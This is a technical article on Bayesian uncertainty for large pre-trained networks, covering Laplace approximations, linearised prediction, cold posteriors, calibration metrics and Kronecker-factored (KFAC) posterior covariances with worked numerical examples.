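# Bayesian uncertainty for large pre-trained networks with Kronecker-structured posteriors

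## Distributions over weights and the uncertainty they give

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. An ordinary network has one value for each weight and so gives one output for each input. A distribution over weights describes many possible networks, and the spread of their outputs estimates how uncertain a prediction is. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the idea for small networks in the 1990s. Large pre-trained networks need further approximations because the distribution's covariance matrix is too big to store. A common remedy is to build that matrix from Kronecker products, each of which combines two small matrices into a large one.

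### What one set of weights leaves out

We write the network as $f(x,\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the vector of all $P$ weights. For a task with $C$ classes, the network has $C$ outputs, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An ordinary classifier therefore already outputs probabilities, but these are not enough to describe its uncertainty.

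The network's output probabilities describe the labels under one particular $\theta$. Suppose three in ten people call a certain kind of blurry photograph a dog and the rest call it a cat. A well-trained classifier gives such pictures a dog probability near 0.3. This is data uncertainty (called "aleatoric" in many papers), and more photographs of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right weights, and it shrinks as data accumulate. A single trained weight vector does not capture it, because the vector does not record how many others would have fitted the training data equally well and given a different output on a new input. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) gives the example of a cat-or-dog classifier that receives a picture of a pizza and still returns two probabilities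 that sum to one.

The confidence can even grow as the input moves away from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) starts from an earlier theorem about networks with the activation $\max(0,z)$. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is an affine function on each. If an input is multiplied by a growing number $\delta$, it eventually stays in one region, where the logits grow linearly in $\delta$ at different rates for different classes. For almost every starting input, the gap between the top logit and the rest therefore grows without limit, and the largest probability tends to one.

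The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends partly on the modeller. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model class and the input features. For example, blur counts as noise if the model is limited to one camera, but as missing information if a second camera could have been added.

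### Bayes' rule for weights

The prior $p(\theta)$ is the distribution over weights before the training data $\mathcal D=\{(x_n,y_n)\}_{n=1}^N$ come in. The posterior is the distribution afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal D)},\qquad p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)=\prod_{n=1}^N p\big(y_n\mid f(x_n,\theta)\big).$$

The denominator is an integral over all possible weight vectors, and for a deep network nobody can compute it. The numerator is familiar, though. Its negative logarithm is

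$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^N\log p\big(y_n\mid f(x_n,\theta)\big)-\log p(\theta),$$

which is an ordinary training loss. The sum is the cross-entropy for a classifier, or a squared error for regression with Gaussian noise, and the last term is a regulariser. With the usual prior, a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\tau^{-1}I$, the regulariser is $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ plus a constant, in other words weight decay. The number $\tau$ is the prior precision. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, give the conversion: a prior precision of $\tau$ corresponds to a weight-decay factor of $\tau/N$.

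Standard training looks for the peak of the posterior, $\theta^*$, so a pre-trained network comes with the centre of its posterior but not the width. Its training settings may also be missing, and Kristiadi and colleagues note that practitioners often treat the prior variance as a separate quantity and tune it after training.

Predictions average over the posterior. The predictive distribution for a new input $x$ is

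$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p\big(y\mid f(x,\theta)\big)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S p\big(y\mid f(x,\theta_s)\big),$$

where the $\theta_s$ are draws from the posterior. The draws also allow a split of the uncertainty. Take two draws and two classes. If both draws give a probability of 0.5, the average has an entropy of one bit, and so does each draw alone: all of it is data uncertainty. If one draw gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is again 0.5 with one bit of entropy, but each draw alone has only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement about the weights. This difference is the mutual information between label and weights, the standard epistemic score for classifiers. Gillis and Trappenberg report one known weakness: it comes out too low when the draws give spread-out but distinct probabilities.

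### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around the trained weights. Expand the loss to second order at $\theta^*$:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)\approx\mathcal L(\theta^*)+\nabla\mathcal L(\theta^*)^\top(\theta-\theta^*)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*),\qquad H=\nabla^2\mathcal L(\theta^*).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero and the middle term drops out. The posterior is proportional to $\exp(-\mathcal L(\theta))$, so what remains is the exponential of a negative quadratic, which is a Gaussian:

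$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\approx\mathcal N\big(\theta^*,\,H^{-1}\big).$$

The precision matrix $H$, the inverse of the covariance, is the curvature of the data term plus $\tau I$ from the prior. With a prior precision of 1, a direction with curvature 99 has variance $1/100$ and standard deviation 0.1, while a direction in which the loss is flat keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1. The method needs only $\theta^*$ and derivatives at that point, so it works without retraining. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux* that even a network downloaded off the shelf can be used. However, the Gaussian covers only one peak of a posterior that has many.

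The exact Hessian $H$ is awkward. For one training example, the second derivative of the negative log-likelihood splits into two parts:

$$-\nabla^2_\theta\log p(y_n\mid f_n)=J_n^\top\Lambda_n J_n-\sum_{c=1}^C r_{n,c}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_c(x_n,\theta).$$

Here $f_n=f(x_n,\theta)$, $J_n$ is the $C\times P$ matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and $\Lambda_n=-\nabla_f^2\log p(y_n\mid f_n)$ is the curvature in the outputs. The residual is $r_n=\nabla_f\log p(y_n\mid f_n)$, which for a softmax classifier is the one-hot true label minus the predicted probabilities. The sum on the right requires second derivatives of the whole network. It can also take either sign, so $H$ may have negative eigenvalues at a point that is not an exact minimum, and training seldom reaches one. If $H$ has negative eigenvalues, its inverse cannot be the covariance of a Gaussian, because it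 would give some directions negative variance.

The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first part, $G=\sum_n J_n^\top\Lambda_nJ_n$. For the usual losses it is positive semi-definite at every $\theta$, and adding $\tau I$ makes it invertible. Dropping the second part is exact if all residuals are zero or if the network is linear in its weights. Immer and colleagues reject zero residuals because a perfect fit to the training labels is unrealistic and a sign of overfitting. They assume linearity instead, so using $G$ in effect replaces the network with its first-order expansion around $\theta^*$.

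The Fisher matrix leads to the same place from another side. It is the average outer product of log-likelihood gradients, with labels $\hat y$ from the model's own predictions, summed over the training inputs:

$$F=\sum_{n=1}^N\mathbb E_{\hat y\sim p(y\mid f_n)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log p(\hat y\mid f_n)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\hat y\mid f_n)^\top\Big].$$

By the chain rule, each gradient is $J_n^\top\nabla_f\log p(\hat y\mid f_n)$, so $J_n$ factors out of the expectation on both sides, leaving the expected outer product of the output gradients. This equals the expected negative Hessian of the log-likelihood with respect to the outputs. For softmax classification and Gaussian regression, that Hessian does not depend on the label, so the result is $\Lambda_n$ and $F=G$. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) contains the proof for all exponential-family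 likelihoods with the network outputs as natural parameters, following *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014). Using the true training labels instead of $\hat y$ gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.

For a two-class problem with a single logit, $\Lambda_n$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so confidently classified training examples add little precision to the posterior.

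### Two ways from weights to predictions

With a Gaussian $\mathcal N(\theta^*,\Sigma)$ in hand, where $\Sigma=(G+\tau I)^{-1}$, one route is to sample. Draw weight vectors, run the network with each, and average the probabilities. The other route is linearised prediction, which replaces the network with

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)=f(x,\theta^*)+J(x)(\theta-\theta^*).$$

This function is linear in the weights but nonlinear in the input. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian, so the logits have the distribution $\mathcal N\big(f(x,\theta^*),\,J(x)\Sigma J(x)^\top\big)$, which can be computed without sampling weights.

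Linearising the network usually gives better predictions than sampling networks from the posterior, even though it adds an approximation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Immer and colleagues got 81% accuracy from linearised prediction and 22% from sampling with the same kind of posterior. Sampling underfits because many of the sampled networks no longer fit even the training data.

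They explain this as a mismatch of models. The matrix $G$ describes the posterior of the linearised network, so predictions should come from that network too. They illustrate this with a two-weight classifier, $5\tanh(wx+b)$, on data that step from class 0 to class 1. The true posterior contains only positive slopes $w$, but the Laplace Gaussian is symmetric and also gives some probability to negative ones. With a negative slope, the real network predicts the step backwards, while the linearised network extends the behaviour near $\theta^*$ in a sensible way.

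In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) locate the damage more exactly. A network with more weights than the data can determine has directions $v$ with $J_nv=0$ for every training example. Along these directions $G$ is zero, so the Gaussian keeps the full width of the prior. A step of any length along $v$ leaves the linearised network's outputs on the training inputs unchanged, but it changes the real network's outputs.

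A network with two weights illustrates this. Let $f(x)=w_1\max(0,w_2x)$ with trained weights $(1,1)$, so that $f(x)=x$ for positive $x$. The derivatives with respect to the two weights are then both $x$, so moving the weights in the direction $(1,-1)$ does not change the linearised output. But moving them in that direction to $(2,0)$ makes the real network output zero everywhere. With a prior precision of 0.5, that step is one standard deviation long, so a sizeable share of the samples would lose most of the trained function. Roy and colleagues also tested this explanation by adding training data while keeping the number of weights fixed, which leaves fewer free directions. As expected, the sampled predictions underfitted less.

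The argument applies to the full matrix $G$, and a cruder approximation may not have the same free directions. In a small regression test in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025), linearised prediction clearly outperformed sampling with the full matrix, but sampling did better in some settings with only the diagonal.

### From a logit to a probability

For a classifier, the Gaussian over logits still has to become a probability. With two classes and one logit of mean $m$ and variance $v$, the predictive probability is the average of the logistic function $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ over that Gaussian. The integral has no closed form. MacKay's correction replaces $\sigma(a)$ with the Gaussian cumulative distribution function $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, which has nearly the same shape and does have a closed-form average, and then converts back:

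$$p(y=1\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

For $m=2$ and $v=4$, the square root is $\sqrt{1+\pi/2}\approx1.60$, the corrected logit is $2/1.60\approx1.25$, and the probability is about 0.78. The trained weights alone give $\sigma(2)\approx0.88$. Numerical integration gives 0.775, so the approximation adds very little error here.

The correction never changes the sign of the logit, so, as Kristiadi and colleagues note, it leaves the decision boundary and accuracy unchanged. They also prove that it keeps confidence from approaching one far from the data. As $\delta$ grows, the mean and standard deviation of the logit both grow in proportion to $\delta$, so the corrected logit levels off and the probability approaches a limit below one. This limit depends on the covariance. A weaker prior lowers it, but also lowers confidence near the training data, where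 high confidence may be justified.

### Prior precision, temperature and the cold posterior effect

Temperature is a second control on the width. The posterior at temperature $T$ is proportional to $\exp(-\mathcal L(\theta)/T)$, and for the Laplace Gaussian this multiplies the covariance by $T$. Bayes' rule corresponds to $T=1$. Along a direction in which the data contribute curvature $\lambda$, the variance is

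$$\frac{T}{\lambda+\tau}.$$

Raising the prior precision $\tau$ mainly reduces variance in directions the data don't constrain, while lowering the temperature $T$ reduces it by the same factor in every direction. With $\tau=1$ and $T=1$, the variance is 0.001 in a direction with curvature $\lambda=999$ and 1 in an unconstrained direction with $\lambda=0$. Raising $\tau$ to 10 barely changes the first variance and cuts the second to 0.1. Lowering $T$ to 0.1 instead divides both by ten.

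In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled the posteriors of an image classifier and a text classifier by simulated dynamics, without a Laplace approximation. At $T=1$, the Bayesian average predicted worse than ordinary training, but it improved markedly at temperatures well below one. The best range for the text model was roughly 0.01 to 0.2. This pattern, called the cold posterior effect, is the reverse of what Bayes' rule implies. Wenzel and colleagues interpret a temperature below one as overcounting the data, which should make predictions worse. For example, $T=0.1$ treats every training example as if it occurred ten times and sharpens the prior to match.

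The causes of the cold posterior effect are still in dispute. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) attributes the effect to curated datasets, where nearly every label is right, so each label carries more evidence than the likelihood accounts for. Adding label noise removed the effect and eventually reversed it. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the inputs. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only when the resulting posterior underfits. The review *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) lists several partial explanations but no complete one.

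When the covariance is structured, a best temperature below one may be due to an error in the covariance matrix rather than a problem with Bayes' rule. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) studies approximate posteriors that ignore all correlations between weights, and shows cases in which a suitable cold temperature recovers the predictions of the exact posterior.

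### Calibration, likely mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

People ask three different things of an uncertainty estimate, and a method can be good at one and useless at another.

Calibration means that stated confidence matches actual accuracy: of all predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is the calibration error (ECE). It sorts $M$ test predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_K$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps,

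$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{|B_k|}{M}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_k)-\text{confidence}(B_k)\big|.$$

Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result depends on how one draws the groups. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\log p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)$ at the correct answers, does not depend on groups. It improves with both calibration and sharpness, meaning probabilities close to zero or one where the evidence allows them.

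Calibration error does not measure how well a model ranks its likely mistakes. A classifier with 80% accuracy that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 has zero calibration error, but its confidence does not help decide which predictions a person should check. The AUROC for errors measures this ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so badly calibrated scores can still do well. Comparing models by AUROC requires some care because each model's value is based on its own set of mistakes.

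AUROC also measures how well an uncertainty score detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, with the OOD inputs as the positives. It is the probability that a random OOD input, such as a photograph of a street number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles, has a higher score than a random in-distribution input. It does not depend on whether the classifier's predictions are correct.

Temperature scaling, which is unrelated to the temperature of a posterior, is a simpler way to improve calibration. It divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. With two classes, this does not change the order of the confidences, so neither AUROC can improve if confidence is the score. A posterior can change the order, because MacKay's correction divides each logit by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, and $v$ differs from input to input. Whether the new order is more useful depends on the quality of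 $v$, and hence on $\Sigma$.

### The size of the covariance

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has $P^2$ entries, so a network with a million weights, small by current standards, has a trillion. Symmetry only halves the number to store, and the time needed to invert the precision matrix grows with $P^3$. Keeping only the diagonal makes the matrix easy to store and invert but discards every correlation between weights. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) keeps correlations within each layer and stores two small matrices per layer instead of one much larger matrix.

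## Posteriors with one Kronecker product per layer

### Rules for Kronecker products

The Kronecker product $A\otimes B$ has a copy of the whole matrix $B$ in place of every entry of $A$, multiplied by that entry. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\otimes B=\begin{pmatrix}2B&B\\B&3B\end{pmatrix}.$$

If both matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, the product is a million by a million. It has $10^{12}$ entries, but two million numbers determine them all. There is no need to write out the large matrix, because multiplying and inverting it involve only the small ones:

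$$(A\otimes B)(C\otimes D)=AC\otimes BD,\qquad (A\otimes B)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes B^{-1}.$$

The second rule requires $A$ and $B$ to be invertible. Eigendecompositions combine in the same way. If $A=U_AS_AU_A^\top$ and $B=U_BS_BU_B^\top$, then

$$A\otimes B=(U_A\otimes U_B)(S_A\otimes S_B)(U_A\otimes U_B)^\top,$$

so the eigenvalues of $A\otimes B$ are all the products of an eigenvalue of $A$ with an eigenvalue of $B$.

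To multiply $A\otimes B$ by a long vector, fold the vector into a matrix $V$. If $\text{vec}$ stands for stacking the columns of a matrix, then

$$(A\otimes B)\,\text{vec}(V)=\text{vec}(BVA^\top).$$

In the million-by-million example this takes about two billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

A sum of Kronecker products, $A\otimes B+C\otimes D$, is in general not a Kronecker product, and its inverse has no comparably simple formula. The posterior precision of a layer contains two such sums, one over the training examples and one that adds the prior.

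### The Fisher matrix of one layer

Take a linear layer $z=Wa$ with input $a$ and weight matrix $W$. A bias fits in if we append a constant 1 to $a$ and a column to $W$. For training example $n$, draw a label from the model's own prediction and let $g_n$ be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to $z$. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$ is the $i$-th entry of $g_n$ times the $j$-th entry of $a_n$. The whole gradient is therefore the outer product $g_na_n^\top$, which as a vector is $a_n\otimes g_n$. The multiplication rule then gives

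$$(a_n\otimes g_n)(a_n\otimes g_n)^\top=a_na_n^\top\otimes g_ng_n^\top.$$

One example's contribution to the Fisher matrix is exactly $a_na_n^\top\otimes\mathbb E[g_ng_n^\top]$, because the input $a_n$ does not depend on the label and averaging over labels therefore affects only the second matrix. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) notes that a single Kronecker product is exact only for a single data point. The full training set gives a sum of $N$ Kronecker products.

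KFAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

$$F_{\text{layer}}=\sum_{n=1}^N a_na_n^\top\otimes\mathbb E[g_ng_n^\top]\;\approx\;N\,A\otimes B,$$

$$A=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N a_na_n^\top,\qquad B=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\mathbb E[g_ng_n^\top].$$

$A$ is the input factor and $B$ is the gradient factor. Immer and colleagues call this step "quite crude". It is crude because the right-hand side, when multiplied out, pairs each example's input with the gradients of every example, so $N$ terms become $N^2$.

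Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, note that the approximation is exact if either the inputs or the gradients are the same for every example. This is trivially true with one training example, and also true in a network without activation functions trained on squared error, where the curvature at a layer's output does not depend on the input. They use such cases to test code, because mistakes are easy to make. For instance, PyTorch stores a weight matrix row by row, and stacking rows instead of columns turns $A\otimes B$ into $B\otimes A$. Confusing the two in a square layer raises no error, because the sizes still match.

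An ordinary forward pass gives the inputs $a_n$ needed to compute the factors, and backward passes give the gradients $g_n$. Averaging exactly over labels takes one backward pass per class, which is a lot of compute for a thousand classes. Dangel and colleagues report that practitioners usually draw one label per example instead, which needs only a single backward pass.

### What the two assumptions discard

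KFAC assumes that weights in different layers are uncorrelated, and that within a layer the inputs are independent of the gradients. Small examples show how each assumption affects a posterior.

For the first, recall the two-weight network $f(x)=w_1\max(0,w_2x)$ with trained weights $(1,1)$. Suppose the task is regression with unit noise, the inputs are positive with squares summing to 100, and the prior precision is 1. The exact Gauss-Newton precision is

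$$\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives each weight a variance of 0.50 and the pair a correlation of $-0.99$. The data fix the product of the two weights but not how to divide it between them. Each weight is a layer of its own here, so KFAC sets the off-diagonal entries to zero. Each variance then drops to 0.0099, fifty times too small. The variance of the linearised prediction moves the other way, from about $0.010x^2$ to $0.020x^2$, because the negative correlation no longer cancels part of it. Ignoring correlations between layers can therefore make the weights look too certain and the predictions too uncertain at once.

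A layer with two inputs, two outputs and two training examples illustrates the second assumption. The first example activates only the first input and has a nonzero gradient only at the first output. The second example does the same with the second input and output. The exact Fisher matrix has precision 1 for the weights $W_{11}$ and $W_{22}$ and zero for $W_{12}$ and $W_{21}$. Both Kronecker factors are half the identity matrix, so KFAC gives all four weights a precision of one half, which is too low for $W_{11}$ and $W_{22}$ and too high for $W_{12}$ and $W_{21}$, about which the data contain no information.

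A Kronecker product of two invertible factors also loses the free directions of a large layer, along which the linearised outputs on the training data do not change. With $N$ examples and $C$ outputs, the exact Fisher matrix of a layer has at most $NC$ non-zero eigenvalues. For a layer with a million weights, trained on 50,000 pictures in ten classes, that is at most 500,000, so at least half of the layer's directions are free. The Kronecker product has no zero eigenvalues, although many of them can be tiny.

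Weight sharing complicates the derivation for convolutional and transformer layers. A convolution applies the same $W$ at every position of an image, and a transformer layer applies the same $W$ to every token of a text. The gradient from one example is then a sum of outer products, $\sum_t g_ta_t^\top$, over positions $t$. Squaring this sum produces a term for every pair of positions, so even one example generally doesn't give a single Kronecker product. Two common remedies are "expand" and "reduce". "Expand", the default in the code of Dangel and colleagues, treats every position as a separate training example and ignores the terms that pair different positions. "Reduce" averages the inputs and sums the gradients over positions before it forms the factors.

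### A matrix normal distribution for each layer

Leave the prior out for a moment and suppose that both factors are invertible. The Laplace approximation then gives the weights of a layer the covariance

$$(N\,A\otimes B)^{-1}=\tfrac1N\,A^{-1}\otimes B^{-1}.$$

A Gaussian over matrices with a covariance of this form is called a matrix normal distribution. The covariance between two weights is

$$\text{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{kl})=\tfrac1N\,(B^{-1})_{ik}\,(A^{-1})_{jl}.$$

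One matrix describes how the layer's outputs are related, and the other describes how its inputs are related. This form is restrictive because the correlation between two weights in the same column depends only on their rows, not on the column.

To sample a weight matrix, find $L_A$ and $L_B$ with $L_AL_A^\top=A^{-1}$ and $L_BL_B^\top=B^{-1}$, for instance by Cholesky decomposition. Fill a matrix $Z$ of the same shape as $W$ with independent standard normal numbers and compute

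$$W=W^*+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\,L_BZL_A^\top,$$

where $W^*$ holds the trained weights. By the rule for $\text{vec}$, the random part has exactly the required covariance. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, inverting the factors takes on the order of $10^9$ operations each, compared with $10^{18}$ for the full matrix.

Linearised prediction has a simple form too. Let $M$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the layer's output $z$. The layer adds

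$$\tfrac1N\,(a^\top A^{-1}a)\;MB^{-1}M^\top$$

to the covariance of the logits for a new input. The number $a^\top A^{-1}a$ measures how unusual the layer's input $a$ is compared with those in training. Suppose the first coordinate of $a$ had a mean square of 1 in training and the second 0.01, with no correlation between them. An input $(1,0)$ scores 1, and an input $(0,1)$ scores 100. Unfamiliar pictures can thus get wide predictions from a posterior whose construction never involved any unfamiliar pictures. For this to work, though, they must also look unusual to the layer, which nothing guarantees.

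### Adding the prior

An isotropic prior adds $\tau I$ to the precision, making it $N\,A\otimes B+\tau I$. This sum is generally not a Kronecker product, so the sampling formula above no longer applies directly.

*A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) used KFAC to build a posterior for already trained networks. The Laplace approximation had fallen out of favour as networks grew and their Hessians took too much computation. According to *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022), Ritter and colleagues were the first to reverse this. They compared their method with a diagonal Laplace approximation and with dropout, which switches off random units and treats the variation in the output as uncertainty. The Kronecker-factored posterior gave better uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution data and was more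 robust to simple adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input made to cause errors. They also applied the method to a convolutional network that was state of the art at the time.

Ritter and colleagues kept the Kronecker form by adding part of the prior to each factor, a step known as damping:

$$(\sqrt N A+\sqrt\tau I)\otimes(\sqrt N B+\sqrt\tau I)=N\,A\otimes B+\tau I+\sqrt{N\tau}\,(A\otimes I+I\otimes B).$$

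The first two terms on the right are correct. The rest is an error that can only increase the precision, and so makes the posterior too narrow. The error can be large. Suppose $\sqrt N A$ has an eigenvalue of 100, $\sqrt N B$ has an eigenvalue of 0, and $\tau=1$. The data contribute $100\times0=0$ in the corresponding direction, so the precision should be the prior's 1. Damping gives a precision of $(100+1)(0+1)=101$, so the variance is about a hundredth of what it should be. *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2024) also objects to damping in a posterior, while noting that it is common in optimisation. Damping helps to keep an optimiser's steps stable, but it distorts the posterior's width, which is the quantity of interest here.

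Immer and colleagues compared sampling with linearised prediction on CIFAR-10, including a damped posterior in the comparison, and used pictures of house numbers as the OOD inputs. They used KFAC for all posteriors and chose a separate prior precision for each method on held-out data.

| Prediction | Accuracy | NLL | Calibration error | AUROC for OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
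| Sampling, exact prior | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| Sampling, damped prior | 80.8% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| Linearised, exact prior | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |

Damping almost completely prevents the collapse in accuracy that sampling causes. Immer and colleagues suggest that this is why Ritter and colleagues' method worked even though it predicts by sampling. Two errors partly cancel because the sampled networks would predict badly far from the trained weights, and damping keeps them close. Linearised prediction with the exact prior detects the house numbers better, but the damped version has lower NLL and calibration error here. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, linearised prediction did better on all four measures.

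Using the exact prior costs almost nothing extra. The matrix $U_A\otimes U_B$ contains the eigenvectors of $A\otimes B$, and adding a multiple of the identity to a matrix changes only its eigenvalues:

$$N\,A\otimes B+\tau I=(U_A\otimes U_B)\,(N\,S_A\otimes S_B+\tau I)\,(U_A\otimes U_B)^\top.$$

The matrix in the middle is diagonal, so its inverse and square root are immediate. If $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_i$ are the eigenvalues of $A$ and $B$, a sample is

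$$W=W^*+U_B\,Y\,U_A^\top,\qquad Y_{ij}=\frac{Z_{ij}}{\sqrt{N\alpha_j\beta_i+\tau}}.$$

Strictly speaking, this is no longer a matrix normal distribution, because its covariance is not a Kronecker product. Storing it requires the same two dense matrices per layer plus their eigenvalues, which take up little memory.

The decomposition also lets us tune the prior precision $\tau$ with little computation, since $\tau$ appears only in the diagonal part. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) states that the computation for an update is proportional to the number of weights, once the factors and their eigenvalues are known. Trying fifty values of $\tau$ therefore requires only one decomposition.

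Later work applied KFAC posteriors with linearised prediction to much larger networks. For example, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) used this combination for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

Even when the prior is exact, the approximation of the Fisher matrix can still be poor. In 2018 Thomas George and colleagues proposed improving it for optimisation by keeping the eigenvectors from KFAC but recomputing the eigenvalues from the data. *Estimating Model Uncertainty of Neural Networks in Sparse Information Form* (Lee, Humt and colleagues, 2020) adopted this method for the Laplace approximation.

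Let $v_j$ and $u_i$ be eigenvectors of the input and gradient factors. For the direction that combines them, KFAC and the correction use these eigenvalues:

$$\text{KFAC: }\;\frac1N\Big(\sum_n(v_j^\top a_n)^2\Big)\Big(\sum_n\mathbb E(u_i^\top g_n)^2\Big),\qquad\text{corrected: }\;\sum_n(v_j^\top a_n)^2\,\mathbb E(u_i^\top g_n)^2.$$

The corrected value is the exact Fisher curvature in that direction. Computing it takes another pass through the data, because the eigenvectors must be known first, and storing the corrected values takes one extra number per weight. The prior still adds $\tau$ to each eigenvalue. For a fixed set of orthonormal eigenvectors, the corrected eigenvalues give the closest approximation to the true matrix in Frobenius norm (the square root of the summed squared entries), so the correction is never worse than KFAC by that measure.

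How much the correction helps depends on the eigenvectors. In the earlier example of a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the exact Fisher matrix is diagonal with entries $1,0,0,1$. Both factors are multiples of the identity, so any orthonormal pair of vectors can serve as eigenvectors. With the coordinate axes, the correction recovers the exact matrix. With axes turned by 45 degrees, all four corrected eigenvalues are one half, the same as in KFAC.

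### An exact diagonal and fewer eigenvectors

Lee and colleagues add another correction. The diagonal of the exact Fisher matrix is cheap, since it is just the sum of the squared gradients of each weight. They therefore add a diagonal matrix $D$ that makes up the difference:

$$F_{\text{layer}}\approx(U_A\otimes U_B)\,\Lambda\,(U_A\otimes U_B)^\top+D,$$

where $\Lambda$ holds the corrected eigenvalues. In the example with turned axes, $D$ has the entries $\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12$, and the sum is again exact.

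Eigenvalue correction preserves the sum of the diagonal, so the entries of $D$ add up to zero, and some are negative unless all are zero. Negative entries are a problem because a precision matrix needs positive eigenvalues and the sampler described below divides by the square root of $D$. Adding the prior precision helps by raising every entry. Dropping some of the eigenvalues also helps, because $D$ then includes their contribution to the diagonal.

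The method's name mainly refers to dropping eigenvalues. The information matrix is another term for the precision matrix, and "sparse" here means that most of its eigenvalues are close to zero when a network has many more weights than it needs. The directions with near-zero eigenvalues have the largest variances in the covariance matrix, so truncating the precision is safer than truncating the covariance. A dropped direction keeps the precision supplied by the diagonal $D$ and the prior.

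An ordinary low-rank approximation keeps the eigenvectors with the $K$ largest eigenvalues. For a layer with a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, each eigenvector has a million entries, so storing 100 of them takes 100 million numbers. With a Kronecker-factored matrix, each eigenvector is the Kronecker product of two vectors with 1,000 entries, one from each factor. Lee and colleagues store only the vectors from each factor that occur in the top $K$ pairs, which takes at most 200,000 numbers when $K = 100$.

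The drawback is that the method keeps some extra eigenvalues. Suppose the three largest belong to the pairs $(v_1,u_1)$, $(v_1,u_2)$ and $(v_2,u_1)$. Storing $v_1,v_2,u_1$ and $u_2$ brings in the pair $(v_2,u_2)$, so the method keeps its eigenvalue too. The final rank $L$ is the number of stored input vectors times the number of stored gradient vectors, which is $K^2$ if no two of the top $K$ pairs share a vector.

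To sample, collect the kept part in $V=D^{-1/2}(U_a\otimes U_b)\Lambda_L^{1/2}$, where $U_a$ and $U_b$ hold the stored vectors and $\Lambda_L$ the kept eigenvalues. With $z$ a vector of independent standard normal numbers, a sample of the layer's weights has the form

$$\theta=\theta^*+D^{-1/2}\big(I-V\,R\,V^\top\big)z.$$

Computing the $L$ by $L$ matrix $R$ requires Cholesky decompositions and inversions of matrices of that size, so the number of operations grows with $L^3$ rather than with the cube of the number of weights. This is trivial at $L=100$, but the worst case for $K=100$ is $L=10{,}000$, where $L^3$ is $10^{12}$.

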